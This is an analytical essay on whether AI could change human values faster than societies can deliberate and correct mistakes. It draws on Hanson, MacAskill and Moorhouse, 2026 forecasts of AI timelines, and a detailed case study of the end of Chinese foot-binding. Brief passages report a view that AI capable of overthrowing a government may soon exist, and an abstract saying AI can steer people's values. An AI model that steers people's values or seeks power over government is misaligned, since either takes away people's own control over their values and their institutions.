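# The speed of AI-driven value change and the time left for deliberation

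## The argument that AI could change values too fast

Human values change. Over the past few generations people in many countries have revised what they think about marriage, religion, war and the raising of children, and most of these revisions took decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make such changes much faster, by altering the conditions in which people live and by taking part in the conversations in which they form their views. The argument from speed is the claim that AI-driven value change would be worse than ordinary generational change because it would leave too little time to examine and correct it. Step by step, it runs as follows:

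1. The values that people in a society hold change over time.
2. A change can be a mistake: the new norm may be worse than the old one.
3. Societies correct such mistakes through argument, through experience of the results, and through generational replacement, as younger people with other views take the place of older people who die.
4. Argument, experience and generational replacement all take time.
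5. AI shortens the time available, because the next change arrives sooner or because the present one becomes hard to undo sooner.

It follows that more mistakes will go uncorrected when AI drives the change.

Few people dispute the first premise outright. *Old Folks See Culture Change*, by the economist Robin Hanson, lists shifts from a single lifetime: parents give children far more attention, religion and patriotism have declined, acceptance of homosexuality has grown, and norms against racist and sexist language have hardened. Hanson finds it shocking that nobody seems to choose such changes beforehand or evaluate them afterwards. This bears on the third premise, because if societies seldom examined their value changes even when they had decades to do it, the slow pace of the past allowed less correction than the argument assumes, and losing it would do less harm.

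The step from the fifth premise to the conclusion also relies on the unstated assumption that correction will speed up less than change does. AI might speed up correction by helping people argue, gather evidence and spot errors. Whether it would help enough depends on what "speed" means, and several other terms also need defining first.

### Values, correction and delay

Value change is a change in what people hold to be good, right or worth pursuing. A woman who gives up meat because she has come to think it wrong to kill animals for food has changed a value. If she gives it up because her doctor warns her about cholesterol, she has changed a factual belief, and if she does so because the only butcher in town has closed, her options have changed.

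People can also change a value without replacing it with another. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) uses the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's list from the 1960s: people may acquire or abandon a value, it may spread differently through society, and people may rank it differently against others, apply it to new things, or change the standard for meeting it. Nickel adds "emergent" change, in which a group adopts values for an activity so new that they displace no older value. For example, a teenager in 1990s California goes online and comes to prize anonymity and open access. This kind of change is easy to miss because there is no old norm for anyone to defend. Nickel also warns against assuming that a whole society moves together from one set of values to another. The sexual revolution took different paths among different groups of Americans, so any single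 figure for how fast "society" changed is an average over people who may have been moving in different directions.

Deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against a change, in public and in private, as when a couple spend a winter arguing over whether to raise their children in a religion that only one of them holds. Correction means noticing that a new norm is mistaken and revising or reversing it. For example, a family might decide to have no secrets, find after some months that nobody confides in anyone, and allow privacy again.

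Feedback delay is the time between adopting a norm and seeing the results by which people can judge it. Parents who resolve never to say no to a toddler learn within a week how this affects bedtime, but they need twenty years to learn how it affects the adult their child becomes. Lag is the gap between the norms people hold and those that suit their present circumstances. For example, a grandmother who grew up with food rationing may still make everyone clear their plates, even though overeating is now the usual danger in her house. Lag gives the other side of the argument some support, because norms that change slowly also do harm when circumstances change quickly.

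Feedback delay matters because a society can change a norm faster than it can learn how the change turned out. Suppose a kind of norm takes 20 years to show its effects. A society that changes such a norm every 40 years sees how each version turned out before adopting the next. If it changes the norm every two years, it will have adopted ten versions by the time the effects of the first appear, and it will struggle to tell which of the ten caused what it sees. More debate can help it choose among the ten, but the effects of each will still take 20 years to appear.

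### How a society's average view moves

The average opinion in a survey can change because people change their minds or because younger people replace older ones, which is called generational replacement. For example, a town might have 50 older adults, 10 of whom approve of cremation, and 50 younger adults, 30 of whom approve. Over the next 25 years, the older 50 die, the younger 50 grow old without changing their views, and 50 new adults arrive, 40 of whom approve. Approval rises from 40 people to 70, even though no one has changed their mind.

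The same town could also go from 40 to 70 with the same residents throughout, if 30 of the 60 opponents attended a few funerals, talked it over and changed their minds within three years. This would be within-person change. A pollster who asked only for the town's average would see the same rise in both cases, over 25 years in the first and three in the second. Firebaugh's *Where does social change come from?* argues that public opinion can change because "publics change", and uses repeated surveys to separate this effect from individuals changing their minds.

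Lasting change in an individual adult's views appears to be uncommon. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, that the same people answered three times over about four years. Under an updating model, in which people change their views and the changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. Under a settled model, in which people's answers fluctuate around a fixed view, the first and second answers should predict the third about equally well. Across 536 sets of answers, the settled model fitted better in 71 percent and the updating model in 16 percent, with the rest inconclusive. Even where the updating model fitted better, the method could not show how many people had changed.

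Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, analyzed 56 survey items from eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They compared a model in which year of birth alone predicts a person's opinion with one in which each birth group's average can change over time. The harder a topic was to talk about, the more of the change in opinion came from differences between birth groups. The surveys questioned different people each time, so the researchers could not track changes in individuals' opinions.

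These findings pose a real difficulty for the fifth premise. Generational replacement depends on how fast people die and come of age, and AI does not speed that up for humans. A very fast change in human values would therefore have to happen within living adults, who on this evidence seldom change their views for good. However, the American interviews date from 2006 to 2014, before anyone could talk through a moral question with a machine, and Vaisey and Kiley allow that major public events do shift adult opinion durably. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also suggest that delicate opinions remain stable partly because people rarely discuss them and so get few cues to reconsider. If they are right, a private conversation partner who is always available might make those opinions more likely to change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, argues that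 AI systems have a growing capacity to steer how people's values develop, so designers must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways of doing so.

### Three measures of speed

Much of the disagreement about pace comes from people measuring different things. The most obvious measure is change per calendar year, meaning how far approval of a practice moves from one annual survey to the next.

Change per lifetime is the calendar rate multiplied by the length of a life, so it can rise just because people live longer. In *Terrorists and High-Speed Surfers*, the sociologist Hartmut Rosa (2011) explains why the lifetime is a natural yardstick. The three or at most four generations alive together can pass on first-hand memories covering some 80 to 100 years. When the basic conditions of life take longer than that to change, people hardly notice the change, and sons expect to follow their fathers'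 trades. When conditions change within that span, each generation expects to differ from its parents and chooses its own trade, usually once. When they change within a single working life, people have to choose repeatedly. Bart Zantvoort, summarising Rosa, dates the slowest pace to before about 1800 and the middle one to roughly 1800 to 1970. Rosa's indicators are family structure and occupation, which track values only indirectly, and he concedes that sociologists have no agreed way to measure rates of social change.

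The speed of value change can also be measured relative to how fast people think and learn. If a society's norms shift twice as fast, but its members need only half the time to discover whether a norm works, nothing has sped up on this measure. The argument from speed depends on this relative measure because the worry is that values will change faster than people can correct mistakes. A high rate per calendar year therefore proves little by itself. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases conversations about AI that Hanson recorded. According to Lantz, Hanson thinks the economy could double every year and its leading actors would still adapt, while the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people are barely coping with the present rate.

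Relative speed also depends on which obstacle takes longest to overcome. AI could shorten the search for arguments from months to minutes, but children would still take years to grow up. Faster thinking therefore does not proportionately speed up the correction of norms about child-rearing, marriage or old age.

### Hanson's reply: overlapping generations

The best-known argument that AI raises no special problem of values centres on the lifetime measure. Robin Hanson makes it in a comment, published in the 2013 anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*, on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012). In that paper, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned that machines far more capable than humans might incidentally destroy what humans value unless their makers specifically programmed them to preserve it. Hanson quotes the warning with "descendants" in place of the words for machines,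 and argues that it applies equally well to them.

The argument starts from three long trends: humanity's total capacity has grown; that growth has sped up in a few great jumps, such as the moves to farming and then to industry; and values have changed faster whenever capacity grew faster. If these trends continue and lifespans hold steady or lengthen, each generation lives through more change than the one before. Older people then share the world with younger people who hold different values and have more power. Hanson concludes that this clash follows from acceleration in general, and that it matters little whether the descendants are "machines or biological meat".

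In a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson gives rough figures for the acceleration. The forager population doubled about every hundred thousand years and the farming population about every thousand, while the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to a few months or less. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, which Hanson published in 2023, puts the likely speed-up over the next century or so at more than fiftyfold. If values kept pace with a fiftyfold speed-up, a life of 75 years would contain as much change as 3,750 years at the present rate. Whether they would is uncertain. Hanson gives growth figures for capacity but no comparable figures for values, and the surveys of adult opinion suggest that human minds may not keep up with an economy that doubles every few months. If they did not, the gap between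 older humans and newer minds would be even wider, which is the clash Hanson predicts.

Critics deny that the family comparison holds. One, in the forum post that reprints Hanson's comment, objects that a computer virus could also be called a "child", yet nobody would conclude that it deserves the latitude people give their children. The comparison therefore requires evidence that AI systems resemble descendants in the ways that matter. A reader adds that past generations quarrelled over gods and enemies, whereas a machine might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Hanson expects AI systems to inherit a good deal from the people who build and buy them, and he considers the remedy Muehlhauser and Salamon favour, central control over the values of all successors, dangerous in itself.

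If Hanson is right, rapid value change is a real concern, but it is a mistake to blame AI for it. His reply also raises the question of whether people who find the argument from speed persuasive really object to the speed or to the new values. In Lantz's paraphrase, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answers that the rate is what matters. On this view, people can accept a change of one percent per generation even if it eventually leads somewhere very strange, but an abrupt takeover alarms them, partly because it gives them less chance to influence whatever replaces them. The AI researcher Katja Grace objects to the outcome instead, since a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows would be bad whenever it came. People who would still object if the same final values arrived over a thousand years, through ordinary parents and children, are objecting to the values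 rather than the speed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, replying to Hanson, considers whether reason drove the change, a question that fits neither answer neatly. One can hope that Aristotle would have come to agree with the arguments against slavery if he had heard them. Hanson's account of history gives little support to that hope, because it attributes most value change to competition and circumstance. Carlsmith points out that if values drift without reflection until they would horrify us even if we fully understood them, it is hard to see why we should welcome the result. On this view, slow drift can be as bad as fast drift, and more time helps only if people use it to reason.

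This section compares cases that differ in how fast values changed, how much debate came first, how long feedback took and who decided, because these differences can help separate the complaints. The cases include the end of foot-binding, the abolition of slavery, communal child-rearing on the kibbutz, the French Revolution and the AI assistants now in use.

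## The forecast of a century of change in a decade

The argument from speed assumes that AI will shorten the time people have to examine and correct a change of values. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the fullest case for expecting this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They forecast that AI capable of doing research will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and they include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances in that progress, as well as machines.

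"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates such a decade by compressing the developments of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts some seven months. After the European empires break up, 30 new states write their constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis, which really lasted 13 days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the administration had been forced to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

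A century of change compressed into a decade would also include a great deal of value change. For the past century, MacAskill and Moorhouse list universal human rights, second- and third-wave feminism, decolonisation, animal rights and environmentalism, as well as fascism and state communism. If all of these had arrived in the decade after 1925, someone who turned 20 that year would have met them all by the age of 30, and would have had to work out within those ten years which deserved support and which deserved resistance. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in a footnote that a century may be too short a comparison, in which case a better one is the past thousand years, which brought abolitionism, democracy and the decline of belief in God.

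### Why uneven acceleration matters

If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. Kennedy would also think ten times faster, so 20 minutes would serve him as well as the original three hours or so. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a difficulty because some things do not speed up, above all human thought, learning and conversation. Many institutions also keep fixed timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must give 15 days' public notice of an advisory meeting, and it held the key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

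Speeding up technology is equivalent to slowing people down by the same factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving on its real dates while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of the usual waking time. People would have less time to understand each new development and would probably make mistakes more often.

This second picture understates the problem for values, because the sleepy century still lasts a hundred years. Its inhabitants have little time to argue, but new generations still replace old ones at the normal rate. If a century of technological change really happened in a decade, generational replacement would hardly have begun by the end of it.

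AI might give people back some of the lost time for argument, but governments could be late to benefit. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill says that companies may quickly hand decisions to AI systems. He expects governments to move much more slowly because of data privacy, procurement rules and doubts about giving political power to a machine. If he is right, the companies that develop and sell new products would speed up before their regulators do.

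MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that such a decade would bring unusual difficulties for which people should prepare now. They expressly decline to claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress. Speaking for himself, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects the change to be too fast and recommends slowing it, but he also suggested that economic growth of around 10 percent a year would be a good rate. China grew at about that rate in its fastest years, and most rich countries grow far more slowly, so he objects only to speeds well beyond any that people have yet achieved.

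### The growth of research effort

The forecast starts by comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. Human research effort, which depends on the number of researchers and their productivity, grows by about 4 percent a year. AI research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse measure by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, grows about 25-fold a year. They get that figure by multiplying two yearly increases. Developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models each year, and each unit of that power does about ten times as much work at a given level of ability. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the human rate.

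Growth of this kind is easy to overlook until late. Suppose AI systems do a thousandth as much research as humans. A year later they do about a fortieth as much, and total research has barely increased. After two years they do more than half as much, and after three they do well over ten times as much. From then on, total research grows at roughly the same rate as AI research.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easier discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard economic model of innovation and find that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In their cautious scenario, developers can no longer make training runs bigger and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. AI research effort still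 grows fivefold a year once it has caught up with human effort, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the model, that is enough for more than three centuries of progress.

Research also needs laboratories, materials and time, and thinking harder cannot shorten a ten-year drug trial to one year. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. They also point out that progress is an average over many fields, so medicine could stall while mathematics and computer science advanced quickly. Mathematics has since progressed much as they expected. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) recalls that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, whereas in the autumn of 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list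 of famous open questions.

A faster version of the forecast depends on whether AI can keep accelerating its own development without any increase in staff or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition for it uses elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one percent change in another:

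*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1*

They estimate the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or roughly 0.15, for the loop to sustain itself. This means that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many tests of AI, would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated it. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, although the gain per point had been rising. This does little to weaken the century-in-a-decade forecast, because the cautious scenario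 assumes no such loop, but it matters more for when the decade might begin.

### How soon the decade might begin

In November 2026, several AI forecasters brought their dates forward, partly because of an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR put the company's rate of AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

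Three months earlier, in August, the same group, the AI Futures Project, had hardly changed its dates. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only even odds of such a researcher before 2029. A forecast that moved so far in three months could move again. Patel also changed his mind during 2026. He first thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but later expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks progress could be even faster. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary of his view that, if nothing slows development, there is a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

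Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on November 27, gives Erdil's median date as 2040. Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks their improvements would probably build on one another and greatly accelerate progress, but Erdil sees too little evidence to expect that.

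The longest forecast comes from a panel of experts and experienced forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that their median date was 2050 for AI that surpasses the top tenth of experts in 90 percent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. This forecast deserves less weight than the others because the survey predates the advances of the summer and autumn, and forecasters of this type have a poor recent record on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. Other forecasts have overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*,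 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their own well-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

Even Erdil's comparatively slow forecast leaves only about 14 years before full automation, when machines can do all human work. If people adopted a new norm of upbringing today, children raised under it from birth would not yet be adults by then.

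### From fast technology to fast value change

All these dates concern what machines will be able to do, and predicting what people will value takes a further step. Hanson's forecast of a more than fiftyfold speed-up covers values too, because he expects culture to keep pace with technology and the economy, as he thinks it roughly has for a hundred thousand years. A fiftyfold speed-up would be five times the tenfold speed-up of the compressed century, though Hanson allows much longer for it to arrive.

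The argument from research effort does not cover how the public adopts new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse write of the "uptake" of human rights and the "spread" of fascism, both of which happen among the public after someone has had the idea. A large population of AI researchers might write the equivalent of every feminist treatise of the twentieth century in an afternoon, but the treatises would change very little until people read them, argued about them at home and began to treat their wives and daughters differently.

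Technology affects values in several ways. It can change the consequences of a choice, as oral contraceptives did by making it easier for women to have sex without risking pregnancy. It can spread ideas to people who would not otherwise encounter them, as radio and the internet have done. It can also raise questions that no established norm answers, including some that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss, such as what rights digital beings should have and who may claim resources in space. Opinions on such questions could form quickly, since few people would have to give up an older view first.

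Contraceptives show a weakness in applying the forecast to values. They are drugs, and drug development is one of the fields that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to accelerate least. They answered the objection about slow experiments by arguing that rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could keep the average up. But a "century" of progress made up largely of theorems and software might contain much less than a century's worth of the inventions that change how families live. However, software now includes programs that talk with people about their lives, and these may affect values more directly than the average invention of the past hundred years.

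Values have followed technology more closely over long periods than over short ones. Over ten thousand years the link looks strong, as farming societies came to differ from foraging ones in ways nobody planned. Over centuries it is much looser. Vegetarianism has long been far more common in India than in China, although for most of that time farmers in both countries had broadly similar tools. Europe stayed mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for more than a thousand years, through the arrival of printing, steam power and electricity. MacAskill describes the rate of technological progress over the past century as very stable, yet in that century dozens of colonies became independent within a few years of one another. Fascists and their opponents also both used radio. Technology may limit which values can survive in the long run, as Hanson thinks, but it is little help in predicting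 what a particular country will believe ten years from now.

Survey evidence that adults seldom change their views permanently also suggests that many existing values could lag behind fast technological change. Norms about work are a likely example. People who grew up admiring those who earn their own living may go on admiring them, and despise themselves for not earning theirs, long after employers have stopped needing human labour.

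So far AI has changed even working life less than its abilities might suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Cunningham and colleagues expect any self-sustaining acceleration to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, while progress in messier areas may remain slow.

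If faster change does reach the wider economy, Cunningham and colleagues think it may do more harm the faster it comes. They mention the "China shock" as a possible precedent. This was a sudden growth in Chinese imports that, according to some economists, hurt workers more because it came so quickly. They also expect laws, regulators and democratic procedures to lag behind, and they warn that rapid change might briefly give political elites extra power, which the elites could use to capture institutions.

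This suggests that norms could change fast even if most people's values do not. A government or a few companies might have to decide within months whether a digital being can own property or refuse to work, before most citizens had thought about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many such decisions to come in quick succession and to be hard to reverse. Children born afterwards would grow up seeing the new rule as normal, and the people who made it might have left office by the time those children were old enough to judge it.

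## The end of foot-binding in China

Families in parts of China gave up foot-binding within about twenty years, after many centuries of the custom. It seems to have begun among dancers at the imperial court in about the tenth century, and it was normal practice by the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). When a girl was about six to eight, her mother usually bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. The most extreme binding produced a foot about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and by one estimate a tenth of girls did not survive them. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) cites an 1835 measurement that 50 to 80 percent of women had bound feet, depending on the place.

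The best-known figures for the end of foot-binding come from Dingxian (formerly Ting Hsien), a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing. The sociologist Sidney Gamble published them in 1943, based on a 1929 study of more than 500 families that World History Encyclopedia describes. According to the summary in Big Think's *How to Change Society*, 99 percent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, and none of those born after 1919 did. Mackie adds a figure of 94 percent for 1899, but mistakenly words all three as if they described the whole population in 1889, 1899 and 1919. The figures make sense only by year of birth, because about half of all the women and girls in the 1929 sample still had bound feet.

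Girls born in 1899 reached the usual age for binding in about 1905, and those born in 1920 in about 1926. Binding therefore went from near-universal to almost nonexistent in roughly two decades. The end point is slightly uncertain because the youngest girls in the survey were still too young for binding.

Most of the mothers who did not bind their daughters' feet must have had bound feet themselves, so as adults they dropped a norm they had grown up with. This seems to conflict with survey evidence that adults seldom change their views for good, but people can abandon a custom without changing their views if they had always disliked it and had followed it for some other reason.

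### How families stopped together

Mackie thinks that the marriage market sustained foot-binding. Parents believed that a girl with natural feet would not find a proper husband, and the families of young men took bound feet as a sign that a bride would be faithful. Parents who disliked the custom bound their daughters' feet anyway, because other parents did. The missionary Justus Doolittle reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought foot-binding useless but felt obliged to conform for the sake of a proper marriage.

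Mackie calls such a practice a convention and compares it to driving on one side of the road. When Sweden changed from the left to the right in 1967, everyone had to switch at the same moment, because anyone who switched early would have driven into oncoming traffic.

The table shows what one family gains from each choice. The numbers are invented, but they follow the shape of Mackie's model.

| | All other families bind | No other family binds |
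|---|---|---|
| This family binds | 1 | 2 |
| This family does not bind | 0 | 3 |

If all the others bind, a family gets 1 by binding and 0 by refusing, so it binds. If none of the others bind, it gets 3 by leaving its daughter's feet alone and only 2 by binding, so it leaves them alone. Either situation can therefore last indefinitely, even though every family would prefer 3 to 1. (Binding pays more in the second column because Mackie assumes that a bound daughter has a greater advantage when she has fewer rivals.)

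If a share *p* of the other families have stopped, averaging across the columns gives a value of 1 + *p* for binding and 3*p* for not binding. The two are equal when *p* is one half. Beyond this tipping point, each family that stops gives the next one more reason to stop, and the custom collapses.

Reformers can start with fewer than half the district. If a third of families agree to stop, each of them gets 3 × ⅓ = 1, as much as it had when everyone was binding, and each further recruit makes them all better off. A member could still do slightly better by secretly binding, which would be worth 1⅓, so members made their pledge in public, where breaking it would damage the family's honour. They also had a reason to publicize the harm that binding did. If they convince people that binding is worth half a point less, its value falls to 0.5 + *p* and the tipping point drops from a half to a quarter.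 A third of families have already stopped, so the rest follow.

The same numbers show how the custom could survive for centuries among people who disliked it. Even if opinion turned against binding until it was worth only 0.1 to each family instead of 1, every family would still do it, because refusing alone was worth 0. Mackie therefore advises reformers to measure their progress by attitudes, since behaviour may stay the same until everyone changes together.

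Missionaries founded the first anti-foot-binding society in 1874 for their converts, and took the idea of a pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise made the first practical, because it meant the daughters would have men to marry. Western women set up a national society for the non-Christian elite in 1895, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Few people foresaw how quickly the custom would end. A book published in 1899 reported that reform-minded Chinese women agreed it was useless but thought it "could only be given up by degrees".

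Evidence from Senegal gives some support for the pledge as a method. Mackie later reported that villagers there who had never heard of his theory invented the same kind of pledge to end female genital cutting. The pledge succeeded in the village of Malicounda, and nearby villages then deliberated for a time and made their own.

### Old arguments and national honour

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah discusses the end of foot-binding in *The Honor Code* (2010), along with the end of duelling and of the Atlantic slave system, as an example of a moral revolution, a large change in a society's moral practice within about one generation. A review in The Independent makes clear that people's behaviour has to change, not only their sentiments.

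Appiah observes that new arguments did not cause any of these changes. Foot-binding "was always painfully crippling", he writes (quoted in The New York Times, 2010), and everyone involved could see that. Influential Chinese scholars had condemned it throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect. Appiah thinks the old arguments began to work when they became connected with honour, which he defined in an interview with Big Think as an entitlement to respect under some code.

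Foot-binding had long been a mark of honour, because small feet showed that a family was genteel. After foreign powers repeatedly humiliated China, reformers such as Kang Youwei argued that the custom shamed the country before the West and weakened it by limiting the work women could do. An educated man who had once been proud of his wife's tiny feet might now feel embarrassed by them. Appiah also agrees with Mackie about the pledges. In an article quoted by *How does repugnance change over time?* (2010), he says that the campaign succeeded partly because it created institutions rather than relying on rhetoric alone.

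If Appiah is right, the slow pace of earlier centuries did little to help people correct the mistake. They had the arguments against foot-binding and plenty of time, but they continued the practice. The delay harmed many women. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (Bossen and Gates 2017) roughly estimates that nearly 200 million women had bound feet in the nineteenth century alone. The reformers finally acted partly out of concern about how China looked to foreigners, which could have pushed them towards a bad norm as easily as a good one.

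### Girls who spun

National honour explains why officials and city families gave up foot-binding better than it explains why villagers did. Before Mackie published his article, the anthropologist Hill Gates told him that the rural women she interviewed almost never remembered hearing propaganda against foot-binding. She and the anthropologist Laurel Bossen later developed a rival account, in which families bound girls' feet to keep the girls sitting still at work.

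Girls began to spin yarn at six or seven, about the age when their mothers bound their feet. One woman from Shaanxi told Bossen and Gates that when she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, made her walk home and then sat her down to spin. Neighbours brought her cotton and paid her in money or steamed bread. Bossen and Gates interviewed just under 1,800 elderly women, and Bossen told CNN (2017) that the custom lasted longest where home-made cloth still earned money and declined once cheaper factory cloth arrived. Melissa Brown, who worked with them, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that the building of a road or railway, not social pressure, ended binding in the countryside.

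Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, tested this on interviews with about 7,500 women born before 1943. Girls who did handwork for sale, wages or barter were a little more likely than other girls to have had bound feet, about 1.24 times as likely in eleven inland provinces and 1.05 times in Sichuan. When the researchers checked this by repeatedly resampling their data, the result held up in Sichuan but fell just short of significance in the eleven provinces, perhaps because different crafts mattered in different regions. Whether a girl's mother had bound feet was a much stronger predictor. However, the encyclopedia article *Bound feet* reports that Shepherd, in 2018, found no connection between handicraft industries and the share of women with bound feet in Hebei, the province that includes Dingxian.

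The interviews also raise a problem for Mackie. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), which draws on 7,314 of them, reports that outside Sichuan, women with bound feet did not marry into significantly wealthier households than other women did, even in age groups in which at least half the girls had been bound. About 99 percent of the women interviewed had married, although only 66 percent of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. The high marriage rate alone is compatible with Mackie's model, since many of these women came of age after the custom had begun to collapse, when natural feet would no longer have put off a husband.

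Mackie could reply that a convention depends on what people expect, even if they are wrong. More than a third of the women linked binding to marriage, and many repeated sayings such as "no footbinding, no marriage". Yet some mothers kept giving this warning after their daughters had unbound their feet. If these mothers still expected natural feet to ruin a girl's chances of marriage, then a change in expectations did not end the custom in their homes.

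The two accounts are partly compatible, as Mackie argued when he saw Gates's early results. A girl's earnings from spinning can be added to the value of binding in the table. When mill thread became so cheap that homespun sold for less than raw cotton, those earnings disappeared, and fewer families had to stop binding before the rest would follow. The loss of earnings would then help explain when a district was ready to change, and the convention would help explain why nearly everyone changed together. The combined account fits the evidence better than either account alone, but nobody has shown that it happened this way in Dingxian.

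### Bans and local differences

Officials tried to end foot-binding by force, with mixed results. China's Manchu rulers banned it in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and again in 1847, but both bans failed. The emperor issued another ban in 1898, which the government soon withdrew and then reinstated in 1905. After the revolution of 1911, the Nationalists and several warlords prohibited it and sent soldiers to suppress it or inspectors to fine families. Many women took off their bindings to avoid a fine and put them back on when the danger had passed.

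Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that girls who had heard of a ban were just as likely to have had bound feet as girls who had not. This is weaker evidence that bans didn't work than it may seem, because parents made the decision and the researchers did not know what the parents had heard. The researchers also adjusted for differences between counties, so their comparison would tend to miss the effect of an inspector who fined every household in a county.

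The pace varied widely from place to place. People in coastal cities appear to have stopped binding in the first two decades of the twentieth century. *What led to the demise of foot binding* reports that in Taiwan, then under Japanese rule, the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920. Generational replacement alone could not have caused so fast a fall, so many women must have unbound their feet. But in most of the northern counties that Brown, Bossen and Gates studied, more than 65 percent of girls born in the late 1920s had their feet bound at some point. The share dropped to half or less for girls born in the next five years. In Luliang, in the south-western province of Yunnan, it stayed above 80 percent even for girls born in the early 1940s. Mothers in some Yunnan villages were still starting to bind their daughters' feet in the 1950s,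 and stopped when the Communist government drew women into collective work outside the home.

A single district could therefore change within a decade or two, while China as a whole took about half a century. People in districts that changed late had many years to learn from places where women with natural feet married and worked without trouble.

### Leaving a convention

Parents in Dingxian stopped binding their daughters' feet suddenly, but by then scholars had argued against the practice for generations and reformers had been organising for about thirty years. The change in Dingxian is therefore poor evidence that a society can think through a new moral question in two decades.

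Parents who stopped binding their daughters' feet also did not have to guess how natural feet would turn out, because women who worked in the fields had them, as did women in the rest of the world. A mother who left her five-year-old's feet alone could still bind them a year later, whereas a broken arch was permanent. People who adopt a value that nobody has yet lived by have no such examples, and they may not be able to go back.

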